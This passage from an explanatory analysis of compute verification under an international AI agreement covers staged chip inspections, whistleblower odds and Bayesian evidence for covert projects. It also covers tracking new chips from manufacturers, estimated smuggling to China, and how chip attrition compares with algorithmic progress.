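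Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a staged approach gives states more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centres. Anyone cheating could use a published schedule to see which cluster sizes inspectors will look for next, and split up their clusters before each deadline. The paper's draft agreement forbids this, but an inspector would have to know about the original cluster to prove it. Governments could reduce the problem by collecting sales records and satellite images before the agreement starts, as the paper recommends.

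Under the staged approach, inspectors have to reduce the amount of unaccounted-for compute faster than better algorithms reduce the significant quantity. Suppose the agreement starts with 1 million H100e unaccounted for and a significant quantity of 11,600. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the significant quantity will be about 430 H100e after three years, and inspectors would have to shrink the gap by a factor of more than 2,300 to get down to it. If restrictions on research slowed the decline to a factor of 1.5 a year, they would have to shrink the gap by a factor of 290. Either would be very hard for a new inspectorate, but the second is at least conceivable if most of the gap turns out to be poor record-keeping.

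### Other kinds of evidence

The parties could also accept that the chip count will be imprecise and rely on other evidence to find covert projects. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for international verification at every scale from 16 to 100,000 H100e. They argue that even a carefully compartmentalised state project involves many people, and that a state would only sign such an agreement if many of its citizens were worried about AI. Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic about finding small sites, which employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

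A simple calculation helps to reconcile these views. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A small cluster run by two people would then have about a 2 per cent chance of being reported that year, compared with 40 per cent for a project with 50 people and 95 per cent for one with 300. The number of people in the whole project matters more than the size of each site, so scattering the chips would not protect a large team. But the state chooses whom to trust and can punish those who talk, so the true chance per person could be much lower than 1 per cent.

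Monitoring researchers adds another source of evidence. If several well-known specialists leave their jobs and nobody can explain where they now work, inspectors have a reason to look more closely at a chip shortfall they would otherwise have ignored. However, a project staffed by unknown people or AI agents would leave no such sign.

Evidence of this kind can justify an inspection even when the chip count cannot. Suppose inspectors think there is a 5 per cent chance that a country has a covert project. A report that is ten times as likely if the project exists as if it doesn't would raise that to about 34 per cent, and a second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise it to 84 per cent. A shortfall of 50,000 H100e would hardly change the estimate if the country's honest errors are often that large.

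An absence of whistleblowers is weaker evidence than a full chip count that balances. The count shows that no chips are missing, but a lack of whistleblowers could also mean that a secret project hasn't leaked. Governments would also have unequal access to this evidence, because a project is more likely to leak in a country with a free press and independent courts than in a closed state. The more open country may conclude that it is taking the greater risk.

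### Following new chips from the factory

The count is least reliable for chips that companies have already sold, and new chips are much easier to follow. Koopmanschap and Barten note that three firms make all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the final packaging. They judge that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from these factories to a monitored data centre, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. If tracking worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of the agreement.

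At the growth rate assumed earlier, the old gap of a million H100e would then fall from 5 per cent of the world's stock to about 0.4 per cent in three years. The hidden chips would also wear out, and Epoch AI thinks a typical chip lasts three to six years.

Tracking new chips is valuable even if this argument fails, because the gap is still growing. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 159,000 H100e to China in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. It also finds that Nvidia's shipments grew almost threefold over the same period, so smugglers may be taking a roughly constant share of a fast-growing supply. Tighter export controls and other factors also contributed to the increase. At the 2025 rate, smugglers move 11,600 H100e every nine days, though recent prosecutions may have slowed the trade. Even so, a year's delay in tracking new chips could add more to the gap than inspectors could find in a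 year of searching.

Scher and colleagues reply that the absolute number of unmonitored chips still matters, and they give two practical reasons to search for the old ones. If governments only invited owners to hand over their chips, China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding some. Governments also couldn't rely on software to locate the chips, because owners could refuse to install an update that reported where a chip was.

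The old gap becomes less dangerous over time only if the number of hidden chips falls faster than the number needed for a violation. If a third of the hidden chips failed each year, towards the fast end of Epoch AI's range, 1 million H100e would shrink to about 296,000 in three years. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the remaining chips would amount to almost 700 significant quantities, compared with 86 at the start. If algorithms improved by only 20 per cent a year, they would amount to 44. At a factor of 1.5 a year, the rate Rahman assumed under MIRI's agreement, the two effects would cancel out and the total would stay at 86.
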